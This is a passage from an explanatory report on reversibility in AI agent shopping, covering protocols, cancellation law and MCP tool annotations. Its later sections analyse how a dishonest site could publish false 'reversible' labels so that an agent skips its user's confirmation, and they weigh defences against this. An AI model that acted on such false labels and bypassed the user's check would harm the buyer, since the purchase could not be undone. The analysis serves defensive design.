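Before a command deletes a database, the prepare step saves a copy of the database's structure and contents, because nothing could rebuild them afterwards. For the lamp, the prepare step would record the discount code.

In one test, the system started with no tools, and an AI agent built them as other agents worked through 71 maintenance tasks on a live computer cluster. Twelve of the resulting 25 tools made changes, and the agent that built them wrote a working inverse for each of the twelve. This suggests that developers could add inverses to many existing functions without much manual work. But the researchers controlled the whole cluster, and the tasks didn't involve couriers, banks or other customers. They also don't report how closely each inverse restored the earlier state.

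Lyu and colleagues do not try to reverse payments or email to outsiders. They label such tools "unrecoverable" and block them until every agent earlier in the fixed order has finished, so the system relies on delay, much as Gmail does. The system also deletes the saved information once an agent's session has finished, since nothing will need undoing after that. A shop would have to keep its copy until the customer's deadline, long after the agent's session had ended.

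### When a request arrives twice or the answer is lost

An agent that loses its connection before the receipt arrives can't tell whether its purchase went through. If it tries again, it might buy the same item twice, but if it gives up, it may report that it bought nothing when the order is already on its way.

The idempotency key prevents the duplicate because the shop stores it with the result of the first request and returns the same receipt if the key arrives again. Shopify's guide *Order MCP* tells developers whose agents follow up on orders not to retry anything within a checkout or payment without such a key. The cancel function needs the same protection, or a repeated request could trigger a second refund.

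The agent also needs a way to find out what happened. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open protocol for shopping by agents that Google and Shopify work on, gives each checkout a status that the agent can look up. According to UCP's *Checkout Capability*, once the shop has accepted a request to complete the purchase, the agent may check the status but must not start a second purchase. If the agent tries to cancel at that point, the purchase may go through first, so the agent must not treat the checkout as cancelled until the shop reports that it is.

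*"Canceled" Doesn't Mean It Didn't Happen* (Bartak, 2026) gives similar advice for messages. If software can't tell whether a message went out, it should keep the status as uncertain, check with the sending service and block automatic resending.

A status helps only if the shop updates it quickly. Shopify advises agents to wait about ten seconds after a purchase before looking up the order. Cancellations and refunds appear in the order record only once they are final, which can take up to 24 hours for some refunds. UCP's format has a "pending" status for such changes, but Shopify does not use it. If the lamp's buyer cancelled ten minutes before the deadline and the record did not change, her agent could not tell whether the request had failed or was still in progress. By the time it found out, she might have to pay for a return. The shop could avoid this by immediately confirming when it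 received her request.

### A receipt that fixes the terms

The receipt has to identify the order and record the terms that applied when the customer placed it. Otherwise the shop could shorten its return period a week later, and neither the customer nor the agent could show what the shop had promised.

UCP covers much of this. Its *Order Capability* requires every order to have an identifier, a link to its page on the shop's site and a reference to the checkout it came from. The shop must also sign each update it sends. The agent's platform checks the signature and whether that shop sold that order, so another business can't falsely report that the lamp order was cancelled. Including a copy of the policies that applied at checkout is optional, but an agent that relied on a right to cancel would need that copy every time.

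UCP's *Schema Reference* lets a shop attach return and refund terms to the cart and the checkout as well, so an agent could read them before it buys. This is also optional, and if the shop attaches nothing, the agent has to follow links to the shop's written policies. Shopify stores a shop's return policy as a block of text, and the example in Shopify's *policy* gives customers 30 days from delivery "to request a return". A language model can read that sentence, but the sentence doesn't specify when the returned parcel has to arrive or who pays the postage.

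Hotel booking has gone furthest in turning cancellation terms into data. According to Booking.com's *Cancellation policies*, travel companies that connect to its system can get the free-cancellation deadline for many rooms when they search and the full fee schedule before they book. After booking, they can check whether the reservation can still be cancelled. This is nearly all the information the traveller's agent lacked when it compared the two hotel rooms.

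These systems also show why a deadline should be an exact time. Travelgate's *CancelPolicy* once stated when a penalty began as a number of hours before check-in, but has replaced that field with a deadline. Travelgate gives no reason, but an agent cannot work out the deadline from a number of hours without the check-in time and the hotel's time zone.

In an example from ZentrumHub's *Cancellation Policies*, a guide for another booking system, free cancellation ends at 11:00 UTC on 14 March, after which the guest pays part of the price. The guide tells developers to display this as "Free cancellation until 14 March 2025". A guest who relied on that text and cancelled that afternoon would have to pay. An agent that used the exact time would avoid the mistake, unless it copied the display text into its notice to the user.

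ZentrumHub separates the penalty's raw value from the amount due. In its example, a value of 1 can mean one night, or 709, while a value of 50 can mean 50% of the price, or 354.50. An agent should compare only the amount due with the user's limit.

Many ordinary shops describe their products with schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines can read. It has terms for a return period, a restocking fee, the type of refund and a link to the returns page. If the shop gives the return period as a number of days, it runs from delivery, so an agent can't work out the exact deadline when it places the order. These terms cover returns but not cancellations before dispatch, when cancelling is cheapest. Schema.org also defines a "CancelAction" for calling off something planned, but it has no field of its own for a fee or a deadline. A shop could combine the return terms with "CancelAction", but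 agents would need a shared convention to know that a particular cancel action reverses a particular purchase. According to W3C's *E-commerce for Humans and AI Agents* (2026), Paola Di Maio compared schema.org with the formats of the new shopping protocols at a workshop on e-commerce and agents in September 2026, and proposed a neutral layer to translate between them.

### A cancel link that a spam filter can't trigger

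The user needs a way to cancel without relying on the agent, which may be offline or may have misunderstood her. Its maker may also have withdrawn it, as OpenAI did with Operator. Retail Today's *Agentic Commerce and the Risk of Increasing Chargebacks* suggests that shops could put a cancel link in the confirmation email if unwanted purchases by agents become common.

Designers of mailing lists discovered the danger in such links years ago. An email can carry an unsubscribe address in its header, the part that mail software reads. Anti-spam software often opens every address in the header to check it, and a sender can't tell that visit from a click by the recipient. If opening the address was enough to unsubscribe, the software removed people from lists without their knowledge. The same fault let Google Web Accelerator delete pages from Backpack. Senders responded by adding a confirmation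 page, which stopped the scanners but also prevented mail software from unsubscribing people who asked it to.

*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), the internet standard also known as RFC 8058, solved this with a second header that signals that mail software can unsubscribe the recipient by sending a POST request with one fixed line of text to the same address. According to CircleID's *One click unsubscription* (2016), the server responds to a GET request with a confirmation form, but a one-click POST unsubscribes the recipient without confirmation. Scanners normally send GET requests, so they receive the form and don't unsubscribe anyone.

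The standard has several other safeguards that would suit a cancel function:

- The address should contain a code that is hard to forge, so that an attacker can't make one up and remove a stranger from a list.
- The request must not include cookies or login details. The address alone has to identify the subscriber and the list.
- The sender's digital signature must cover both headers. If it does not, the mail software should not offer one-click unsubscribing.
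- The mail software must not send the request without the user's consent.

The standard doesn't define how the software obtains consent. A user who tells an agent to "clear out my newsletters" has presumably agreed to many unsubscribe requests at once, but perhaps not to the one for her child's school newsletter. The standard also has no request to subscribe again, so unsubscribing has no declared inverse.

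A shop that adopted this design would put a link in its email to a page with a cancel button, and only the button would send the POST request. The shop would also need a stricter check on who is cancelling. Levine and Herkula accept that anyone with access to a message can unsubscribe its recipient. This is tolerable for a newsletter, but someone who received a forwarded order confirmation could cancel the buyer's order for the last lamp in stock. The shop could ask the buyer to log in or send her a short code, but she may not have an account if the agent checked out as a guest.

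### What agents can cancel today

The cancel function in agent shopping protocols applies to a checkout, not a finished order. According to Stripe, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it developed with OpenAI, has four checkout functions: create, update, complete and cancel. None of them lets an agent reverse a completed purchase.

UCP defines only one operation on a finished order, looking it up. It names a permission for cancelling and returning orders, so its designers evidently expect agents to do this, but the August 2026 version has no call that uses that permission. For returns and other changes, it points to the order page on the shop's site. Shopify's service for agents, based on an earlier version of UCP, likewise has a single tool for reading orders, and an agent can use it only for orders it placed itself.

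In UCP's basic form, the lack of a cancel call matters less because the user has to complete every purchase personally. If the shop and the agent support AP2's signed mandates, however, the agent can complete a purchase while the user is away. A cancellation window would help most with these purchases, but the agent still has no standard call for using it. The agent could open the order page in a browser and use the shop's own cancellation process, if there is one.

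The programme of the September workshop, which W3C held in Zurich with the barcode standards body GS1, suggests that cancellation was not a priority. Google presented UCP and its expansion into food ordering and lodging, and Shopify described running such protocols for millions of shops. Other sessions covered payment, product data, and proof of an agent's identity and authority. None of the session descriptions mentions a cancellation deadline or a function for cancelling an order, though speakers may have discussed them.

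The closest was "The Last Reversible Moment", a talk by Scott Lee of Meridian Verity Group. Lee says the shop's system should check, just before an action takes effect, that the exact action is still acceptable. The check covers the agent's current authority, the terms, whether the user has withdrawn permission and whether the request is a repeat. In the lamp example, the terms number would help check the terms, and the idempotency key would help detect a repeat. The check can't help a customer who authorised a lamp purchase and got the wrong colour.

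### Who gains and who pays

Shops have some reason to offer cancellation. Expedia Group's *Increase bookings with flexible cancellation policies* reports that 47% of travellers say they would never book non-refundable accommodation for a domestic trip. Expedia Group published the figure to persuade owners of holiday homes to relax their terms, and travellers may accept a strict policy if the price is low enough. But if agents could buy refundable items without asking the user and had to ask about everything else, a shop that didn't declare its items refundable would lose some sales when the agent stopped to ask. A commentary published by Mastercard predicts that shopping by agents will grow properly once users consent to every action and can see and reverse it.

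The shop bears most of the costs. It pays to handle returns and loses sales while it holds stock for customers who then cancel. PaymentsJournal's *How merchants should navigate the rise of agentic AI* describes merchants as the one group that doesn't seem excited about shopping by agents, and gives returns as an example of a practical problem few people have examined. Some returns would come from agents buying the wrong thing. Paula Rivero of Digital Link argued at the workshop that an agent can search, compare and pay correctly but still choose the wrong product if it can't identify the exact item the user meant. Vaughn, reporting on the event, warned of a "return-processing nightmare".

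Agents can tie up stock before they buy. Adyen, a payment company that supports UCP, lets an agent cancel a checkout to release the stock reserved for it, but this step is optional. A UCP checkout lasts six hours unless the shop sets another limit. If shops reserved stock for that long, an agent that opened checkouts at ten of them to compare final prices and bought from one could keep the other nine items from other customers for most of a trading day.

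Free cancellation makes the problem larger. Suppose every traveller's agent books refundable rooms at three hotels and later cancels two. A hotel with 20 rooms would then be fully booked with only about seven guests coming. Hotels can accept more bookings than they have rooms because they can predict roughly how many guests will cancel, but those predictions would fail if agents quickly changed how people book. An agent could also check prices every day and, if a $200 room fell to $180, book it again and cancel the first booking. Some travellers already do this by hand, but an agent could do it for every booking with almost no effort.

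A hotel could limit each customer to one open booking per night, though it would not know about bookings at other hotels. It could also charge a $5 cancellation fee, so a traveller who cancelled two spare rooms would pay $10. The agent could still book without asking, because the fee is small and known in advance. A shorter free cancellation period would also help the hotel, but it would leave the user less time to notice a mistake, so a small fee is better for people who rely on notices.

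How much a shop gains from offering cancellation also depends on who pays for an agent's mistake, which industry sources disagree about. The Merchant Advisory Group, an association of merchants, expects in *Agentic Commerce* (2025) that a shop will win most disputes if it delivered what the agent ordered, because the customer authorised the agent. Constantinescu, writing in the trade press, reports Shahar Tal's view that merchants are liable for disputes by default, even when an agent made the purchase. If Tal is right, a free cancellation could save the shop a more expensive dispute later. The shop would gain less if the merchants' association is right, because it could usually keep the payment even when the agent ordered the wrong item.

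At the workshop, the lawyer Claudia Caluori argued that a business that deploys an automated system should be liable for what the system does. If this rule applied to shopping agents, the companies behind them would have a strong reason to prefer shops with a working cancel function. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers, found that most were preparing for agents but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

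Some businesses profit when cancelling is hard. Suppose a service has 100,000 subscribers who pay $12 a month, and 2% of them want to leave each month. If an awkward process delays half of those people by one month, the service earns an extra $12,000 every month. A standard cancel function would remove that income, so the service has little reason to adopt one voluntarily.

Marketing email shows how outside pressure can change this. Levine and Herkula explain that recipients who find it hard to unsubscribe report the messages as junk instead, which makes mail systems less likely to deliver the sender's other mail. According to Suped's *How should one click unsubscribe links handle GET vs POST requests*, Google now requires the one-click unsubscribe method for marketing mail from bulk senders, and Yahoo strongly recommends it.

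The companies behind popular agents could apply similar pressure by favouring shops that declare a cancellation window and honour it. That might work for new purchases, where the shop can still lose the sale. It would have much less effect on a subscription service the user joined years ago, because the service already has her card number and can keep charging her whether or not her agent favours it.

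## Which cancellation rights do users already have?

A company that profits when cancelling is difficult is unlikely to build a cancel function voluntarily, but a law can require one. Where such a law exists, an agent could know that its user can cancel even without a declaration from the website. The agent would have to know which law applies, and that usually depends on where the user lives and what she is buying.

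A statutory cancellation right requires every seller it covers to let the customer cancel the contract. A seller's own policy, such as a hotel's free cancellation, can have the same effect, but sellers don't have to offer one. A card dispute may return the customer's money without settling whether she still owes it. An agent that confused these three would misjudge what its user could get back.

### Fourteen days to withdraw in the EU

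The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU on consumer rights* (2011) provides the broadest statutory cancellation window. A consumer who buys from a business at a distance, including on its website, has 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. For goods, the period ends 14 days after she receives them, or after she receives the last item if the shop sends the order in several parcels. For services, it ends 14 days after the contract is made.

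Because she needs no reason to withdraw, she doesn't have to prove that her agent made a mistake, or even mention that she used an agent. The agent can't determine the exact deadline for goods when it places the order, but she will have at least 14 days, so it can confirm that the order meets a rule such as "at least 24 hours to cancel". She can also withdraw before the parcel arrives, since the directive limits only when the period ends.

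The seller must refund what the buyer paid, including standard delivery, within 14 days of learning that she has withdrawn from the contract. It can delay the refund until it has the goods back or she shows that she has posted them. She pays the return postage unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to tell her that she would have to. Before the buyer orders goods too bulky to post, the seller must tell her how much it would cost to return them.

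Under these terms, the customer in the earlier example would pay only the $7 postage to return the lamp, because the shop would also have to refund the $6 delivery charge. But an agent can make a return more expensive by choosing express delivery. If express costs €12 and standard costs €5, the shop can keep the €7 difference. It can also deduct any loss in value caused by the customer handling the goods more than was needed to examine them.

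The right has many exceptions, and they cover much of what people might ask an agent to buy:

- Goods made to the customer's specifications or clearly personalised
- Goods that spoil quickly, and sealed hygiene products once she has opened them
- Accommodation, car hire, catering and leisure activities for a specific date
- Digital content, once the seller has begun supplying it on certain conditions

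The right does not cover passenger transport, so it helps very little with travel booking. It also does not cover purchases from private individuals. Online marketplaces must tell buyers whether a seller has declared itself a business, so an agent could check this before ordering a second-hand coat.

Under the exception for digital content, customers lose the right to cancel only if they expressly agreed to an immediate start, acknowledged that they would lose the right, and received the seller's confirmation. A checkout may combine the agreement and acknowledgement in a single tick box. An agent that ticks the box to get through the checkout could therefore give up the user's two-week right to cancel. It should treat ticking the box as a separate irreversible action and ask the user first.

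The directive already requires sellers to state much of what a machine-readable declaration would contain. Before the customer orders, the seller must tell her whether she can withdraw, by when and how. That information becomes part of the contract, and the seller can't change it without her express agreement. The seller must also send her a confirmation she can keep, such as an email. The seller would therefore only have to put existing promises into a format software can read.

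If the seller doesn't tell the user about the right to cancel, the cancellation period lasts 12 months longer. To use this extension, the agent would first have to establish that the right existed, and the seller might dispute that.

### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, online sellers must also give customers a way to withdraw on the website or app. This requirement comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673. As Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains, that directive is mainly about financial services, but the new function applies to online contracts more generally. The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* sets out the process:

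1. The seller displays a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, and keeps it available throughout the withdrawal period.
2. The customer gives or confirms her name, the contract, and where to send the confirmation.
3. She presses a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal" or something equally clear.
4. The seller promptly sends an acknowledgement that includes her statement and the date and time she submitted it.

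Crowell & Moring's *From Checkout To Opt-Out* describes withdrawal as cancelling "with a single click", but the legal text requires a separate confirmation. This extra step makes an agent less likely to withdraw just by opening a link.

In the lamp example, the customer's withdrawal counts if she submits it before the period ends, even if a slow connection or the shop delays it. An agent should save the acknowledgement, which she may need as evidence because the directive makes her responsible for proving that she withdrew.

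The duty also covers businesses outside the EU that sell to consumers there, according to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *‘Withdrawal button’ rule set to impact e-commerce in the EU* adds that the button supplements the existing ways to withdraw. If an agent can't find the button, it can still email a clear statement of withdrawal.

An agent may have difficulty finding the button, because the law specifies a label for people to read but doesn't require a code or function name that software would recognise. The button may also be missing. *Widerrufsbutton?* (Halm, 2026) reports that almost one in three of the German online shops examined had no such button on the pages checked. The headline treats these shops as breaking the law, but some may have put the button elsewhere, or may not need one because they sell only exempt goods. An agent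 that looked at the same pages would still have needed another way to cancel.

The 14-day withdrawal period could also change. Retail-News' *Händlerbund fordert 7-Tage-Widerrufsfrist im Onlinehandel* (2026) reports that a German retail association wants the EU to halve the period to seven days as part of a reform of consumer law. The association also wants flat-rate deductions when returned goods have lost value. This is only one side's demand, but it is a reason for developers not to hard-code the 14 days into an agent.

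### Flights and email in the United States

US federal law gives shoppers no general right to return something they bought online, so most returns depend on the shop's policy. Airline tickets are an exception. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013), US and foreign airlines must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel it within 24 hours without penalty. The rule covers only bookings made at least seven days before departure. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, keeps these conditions.

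The airline can choose whether to offer a free hold or a right to cancel after paying. If it offers only the hold, an agent that pays immediately may have no right to cancel. The agent should place the hold instead and let the user decide the next day. A hold is also better for the user because no money leaves her account.

The agent's choice of seller can remove the protection. Daily Passport, a travel site, says the rule does not technically apply to tickets bought through a travel agency, including an online one. An agent that booked through an agency to save $10 could give up the user's only right to cancel a $400 flight. Waiting can have the same effect, because the rule covers a fare booked eight days before departure but not one booked six days before.

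Some airlines offer more than the rule requires. According to Daily Passport, American Airlines allows a full refund if the customer booked at least two days before departure, and Alaska Airlines requires only one day. These policies are voluntary, so an agent needs to check them for each booking.

Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, senders of marketing email must honour an opt-out request within ten business days. If another message arrives three days after an agent unsubscribes, the request may still have worked. Senders only have to keep the opt-out method working for 30 days after sending a message, so an agent clearing out an old inbox may find links that no longer work.

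### Stopping a subscription is not the same as taking it back

US subscription rules mostly concern how easily a customer can stop future charges. They address negative options, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as sales terms that treat the customer's silence as acceptance. A common example is a free trial that becomes a paid plan unless the customer cancels.

In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required sellers to offer a simple online way to cancel. The FTC postponed enforcement from 14 May to 14 July 2025, according to MS Law Group's *FTC's Negative Option Rule (Click-to-Cancel) Vacated by Eighth Circuit*. On 8 July a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds. According to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Days Before Enforcement*, the FTC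 had expected the rule to cost businesses more than $100 million a year but had not published the preliminary analysis that the law requires in such cases. The court did not endorse deceptive subscriptions.

An older FTC rule remains in force, but it covers only prenotification plans, such as a book club that announces its next book and sends it unless the member declines. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers that use negative options to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that the FTC still enforces the act case by case. Users therefore have some legal protection when a seller makes cancelling difficult, but there is no detailed federal standard for how the cancellation process must work.

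The FTC has restarted its rulemaking and, on 11 March 2026, asked for public comments by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). It was still asking whether to amend the older rule at all, so a replacement was a long way off. Some local governments have made their own rules. A New York City rule that took effect on 1 October requires that customers be able to cancel a subscription as easily as they signed up, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett's *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026).

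Even a strong click-to-cancel rule would not make a mistaken sign-up reversible, because it would not oblige the seller to return earlier payments.

The UK's new subscription rules, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, go further, covering reminders and cancellation as well as cooling-off periods, in which a customer can withdraw. In August 2026 the government moved their start from spring 2027 to January 2027, according to Subscription Insider's *UK Accelerates Subscription Rules to January 2027, Shortening Compliance Runway* (2026). TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* notes two earlier postponements and says that only the timing has changed. As of early December 2026, users could not yet rely on these rules.

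The act adds cooling-off periods later in a subscription, for example when an introductory offer ends. Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay* explains that customers can still give up the initial cooling-off right for digital content, but not the later ones. Customers who cancel during a later period get a proportionate refund. Businesses objected that people would "binge and cancel", but the government decided that consumer protection was more important.

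This timing would help users undo mistakes by agents. A user may overlook a free trial that her agent started, because it costs nothing and doesn't appear on her bank statement. She is more likely to notice the first full payment, and the new rules would then give her a new chance to withdraw.

### What a card dispute can and can't do

A customer who disputes a card payment asks her card issuer to take the money back from the seller. She needs a reason, such as goods that never arrived or a charge she did not authorise. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit-card holder has 60 days from the first statement containing the error to dispute it in writing. This is much longer than the airline rule's 24 hours, but it isn't a cancellation window, because changing her mind is not a valid reason.

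Many mistakes by agents would not qualify either. If an agent orders a black lamp by mistake and the shop sends one, the shop has delivered what it sold. The user could argue that she never authorised the purchase, but this might be hard to show if she gave the agent her card details and told it to shop. US law defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The disagreement between the Merchant Advisory Group and Shahar Tal suggests that the industry has not settled who should pay in such cases.

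A successful card dispute reverses the payment but does not cancel the contract. A seller that believes the sale was valid can still claim the price, and the customer may still have goods that she ought to return. Withdrawal in the EU ends both sides' obligations under the contract, along with linked contracts such as an extended warranty bought with a laptop. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a card dispute would belong in R3, because the outcome depends on someone else's decision. An agent should not treat the option of a dispute as a reason to buy without asking the user.

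### Five purchases

The table shows how these rules apply to a customer in the EU for the first four purchases and to a customer in the US for the flight.

| Purchase | Window | Cost of cancelling | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket from an online shop | 14 days from delivery, by law | Usually return postage | Made to measure, or sold by a private individual |
| Concert ticket | None by law | Usually the full price | The organiser's own terms may allow a refund |
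| Refundable hotel room | Until the hotel's deadline, by contract | The hotel's fee, if any | Lost once the deadline passes |
| Streaming subscription | 14 days from signing up, by law | A charge for the days used | May end early if it counts as digital content |
| Flight | 24 hours from booking, by law | None | Late bookings, travel agencies, airlines that offer a free hold instead |

The streaming subscription is the least certain case because the directive treats digital services and digital content differently. Suppose it costs €12 for 30 days and the user withdraws after five. If it is a service that she asked to start immediately, she owes €2 and gets €10 back. If it is digital content and she waived her right of withdrawal at the checkout, she has no legal right to a refund.

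An agent could apply the law to the jacket without the shop's help if it knew that the user was in the EU and the jacket was not personalised. A developer could build in that rule today. But the law gives the user no right to change her mind about a hotel stay booked for specific dates. The hotel itself offers the free cancellation, so the agent depends on what the hotel declares.

The flight's cancellation window barely meets a 24-hour minimum. If a user has set that minimum, the agent would have to notify them as soon as it books, or place a hold and ask them first.

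### Does a purchase by an agent bind the user?

A right to cancel is most useful if the purchase was binding. The EU directive does not determine whether a purchase made by an agent is binding, because it leaves the formation and validity of contracts to each country's law.

US law is more explicit. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows software acting for the parties to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act long predates language models, and a court might treat an agent that ignored its instructions differently from a system that reorders stock when a shelf is empty. But a user who lets an agent shop for her should expect the purchase to bind her.

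UK lawyers still question whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since the software has no legal personality, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, does not address this question in its guidance and, according to Bristows, raises no concerns about the validity of purchases that an AI agent makes for a consumer. This gives sellers some reassurance, but it is not a ruling that such purchases are valid.

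The user probably keeps her cancellation rights when an agent buys for her. She is still a person buying something for private use, and the EU right doesn't depend on who chose the product. The CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*. It also advises businesses to prompt their own agents to respect customers' statutory rights, including cancellation, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law*. A shop therefore could not safely let its chatbot refuse a valid cancellation from a user's agent.

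Rules about what the customer must see before ordering are harder to apply. In the EU, the seller must show the main terms directly before the order and ensure that the customer explicitly acknowledges her obligation to pay. Any order button must be labelled to make that obligation clear. If the seller does not comply, the contract does not bind the customer. UK law has similar requirements, which apply to the retailer and not directly to the agent's provider, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*. CMS adds that the provider could be at risk under other consumer law if the agent's design prevents the retailer from complying.

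When an agent buys through a function instead of a web page, there may be no order button, and the user may never see the terms. A court could decide that the agent acknowledged the obligation for her. If it didn't, she might not be bound by the purchase, even of a non-refundable concert ticket or flight, because the button rule has no exception for either. Worried sellers could require the user to confirm each order personally. That would protect them, but it would also stop an agent from buying anything while she slept, even if the purchase was fully cancellable.

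An agent can also withdraw from a contract that the user wanted to keep. EU law accepts any clear statement of withdrawal from the consumer, and a seller that receives one from her usual email address has little reason to doubt it. The directive does not oblige the seller to restore the contract if the agent was wrong, so the agent should ask her before it presses "confirm withdrawal" for anything that might sell out.

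## What can an agent do when a site's label is missing or false?

The EU's 14-day cancellation period applies whatever a shop puts on its website, but an agent that relies on a hotel's own free cancellation has to trust the hotel's label. If the label is wrong, the agent books without asking and tells the user she has until Friday to cancel. When she tries to cancel on Thursday, she can't get her money back.

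Developers can mislabel an action by accident, for instance by marking a booking function as reversible after testing it only with refundable rates. A correct label can also become wrong, as when a hotel suspends free cancellation over New Year and nobody updates the tool. A shop has a motive to label final-sale goods as refundable if it loses sales whenever an agent stops to ask the user.

Labels are often missing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working MCP servers and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had them on none, so an agent that finds one unlabelled tool on a server can expect the rest to be unlabelled too.

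A label may also carry no information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the hints on 98,291 tools. The destructiveHint was set on 65.8% of them, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, so they couldn't be destructive anyway. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive. One publisher accounted for much of the overlap, presumably because the same template filled in both fields. These are MCP tools, and shops that label their pages through WebMCP may be more or less careful.

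### Why a label that removes a prompt needs more trust

According to Model Context Protocol, when MCP's designers debated how clients could use untrusted labels, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. That is stricter than necessary for some labels. If an unknown shop marks an order as irreversible, the agent can believe it, because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Believing a "reversible" label is riskier, because a dishonest shop would choose that label, and the agent would then skip a prompt that the user may have needed.

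The illustrative rule for when to ask can show how many false labels an agent could tolerate. For a $40 order that the user really can cancel, a prompt prevented an average loss of $0.17. If the label is false and nobody can reverse the order, the figure is 0.03 × 0.6 × $40 = $0.72. When a share *q* of such labels is false, a prompt prevents

(1 − q) × $0.17 + q × $0.72,

which exceeds its cost of 25 cents once *q* passes about 14%. For a $50 order the limit is about 6%, and for a $60 order it is below 1%. A developer who expected 5% of labels to be false should therefore lower the spending cap from $61 to about $52. Even that assumes that false labels are spread evenly, whereas a dishonest shop would probably put them on the goods that customers most often want to return.

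The Model Context Protocol's distinction between a hint and a contract is harder to apply to reversibility than to reading and writing. A client can enforce "read-only" by running a tool without write permission, but no software on the user's computer can enforce a hotel's "refundable" label, because the hotel has the money. A payment company could come close by holding the payment until the cancellation deadline. Otherwise, the user has to rely on a legal contract and may have to argue for her refund.

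Companies that run their own MCP servers have good reason to trust those servers' labels. For other servers, Model Context Protocol reports that most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as the sign of trust. A shopping agent has no such decision to rely on, since it may first encounter a shop a minute before paying it.

### Six remedies

The table shows which label problems each of six remedies could catch. Several of the remedies exist only in part, and no web standard applies any of them to cancellation windows.

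| Remedy | Missing label | Honest mistake | Out-of-date label | Deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic default | Yes | No | No | No |
| Browser rules that a site can only tighten | Yes | If the browser's own rule covers the action | If the browser's own rule covers the action | If the browser's own rule covers the action |
| Independent registry | If it lists the action | If someone checked the entry | Only after the next review | If someone checked the entry |
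| Audit of the cancel route | Yes, for sites it tests | Usually | Only after the next audit | Unless the site recognises the auditor |
| Signed terms | No | Gives the user proof | Gives the user proof | Gives the user proof |
| Liability for false labels | No | Afterwards, if the user claims | Afterwards, if the user claims | May deter it |

A *pessimistic default*, such as MCP's, makes the agent ask the user before taking any unlabelled action. This protects the user from sites that publish no labels, but a site can avoid the prompts by publishing a label, even a false one.

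With *rules that a site can only tighten*, the browser decides when a prompt is compulsory and the site may add others. Sites can already add prompts, since a WebMCP tool can request a confirmation dialog for a sensitive action such as a purchase, according to web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*. No label, true or false, can remove a prompt that the browser requires. If the browser asked before every purchase, a shop with an excellent cancellation policy couldn't spare its customers any prompts. The browser's rule therefore has to let some purchases through without a prompt on grounds that the shop can't alter, such as a low price. It also has to recognise a purchase when the button is marked "Continue".

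The site's own software rarely provides a second safeguard. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) searched the code of MCP servers for confirmation steps and estimated that about nine in ten destructive tools have none on the server side. If the client relies on a false label for one of these tools, nothing else will stop the action.

In an *independent registry*, someone other than the site assigns the labels. Waghmare and Sufi maintain one that links each server's tools to evidence and gives a reason for every class. But it covers only 20 MCP servers, its labels are still drafts, and a reviewer's ratings matched them for only about half of the tools he rated. Labelling is also hard to automate. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, two people went through 40 code repositories and identified 319 destructive tools, of which an automated program had flagged only 54. The program missed many because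 the developers had registered them indirectly or generated them from tables.

A registry suits facts that change slowly, such as whether a shop's cancel function works after payment. It could hardly keep up with a hotel that changes its rates and conditions every night.

An auditor could test the cancel route by buying something, cancelling it shortly before the deadline and checking that the full refund arrives. This would expose a broken cancel function as well as a false label, but one successful cancellation proves little. If a shop wrongly refused 5% of cancellations at random, an auditor who placed 20 test orders would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and would need 59 orders for a 95% chance. A shop that recognised the auditor's name or card could also treat those orders better than other customers' orders.

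Agents could make audits cheaper. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes how the web consultancy Merj gives an agent a task on a site, lets it choose its own steps, and records whether the intended change happened. An auditor could use the same method with "cancel this order" as the task. Judging whether a site obstructs people who try to cancel is harder for agents. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) examines whether they can reliably recognise friction, misdirection and coercion on the portals where people make requests about their personal data under California's privacy law. An auditing agent that gave up on a confusing page might report that the site had no cancel function, so a person should check its findings before anyone penalises the site.

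*Signed terms* are most useful when a site changes its policy. If the hotel digitally signs the cancellation terms and the agent keeps a copy, the hotel can't later claim that a different version applied. In the EU, the pre-order information that sellers must give consumers already becomes part of the contract, so a signature would mainly add proof of what the terms were. But a fraudulent shop can also sign false terms, and a signature doesn't force it to pay refunds.

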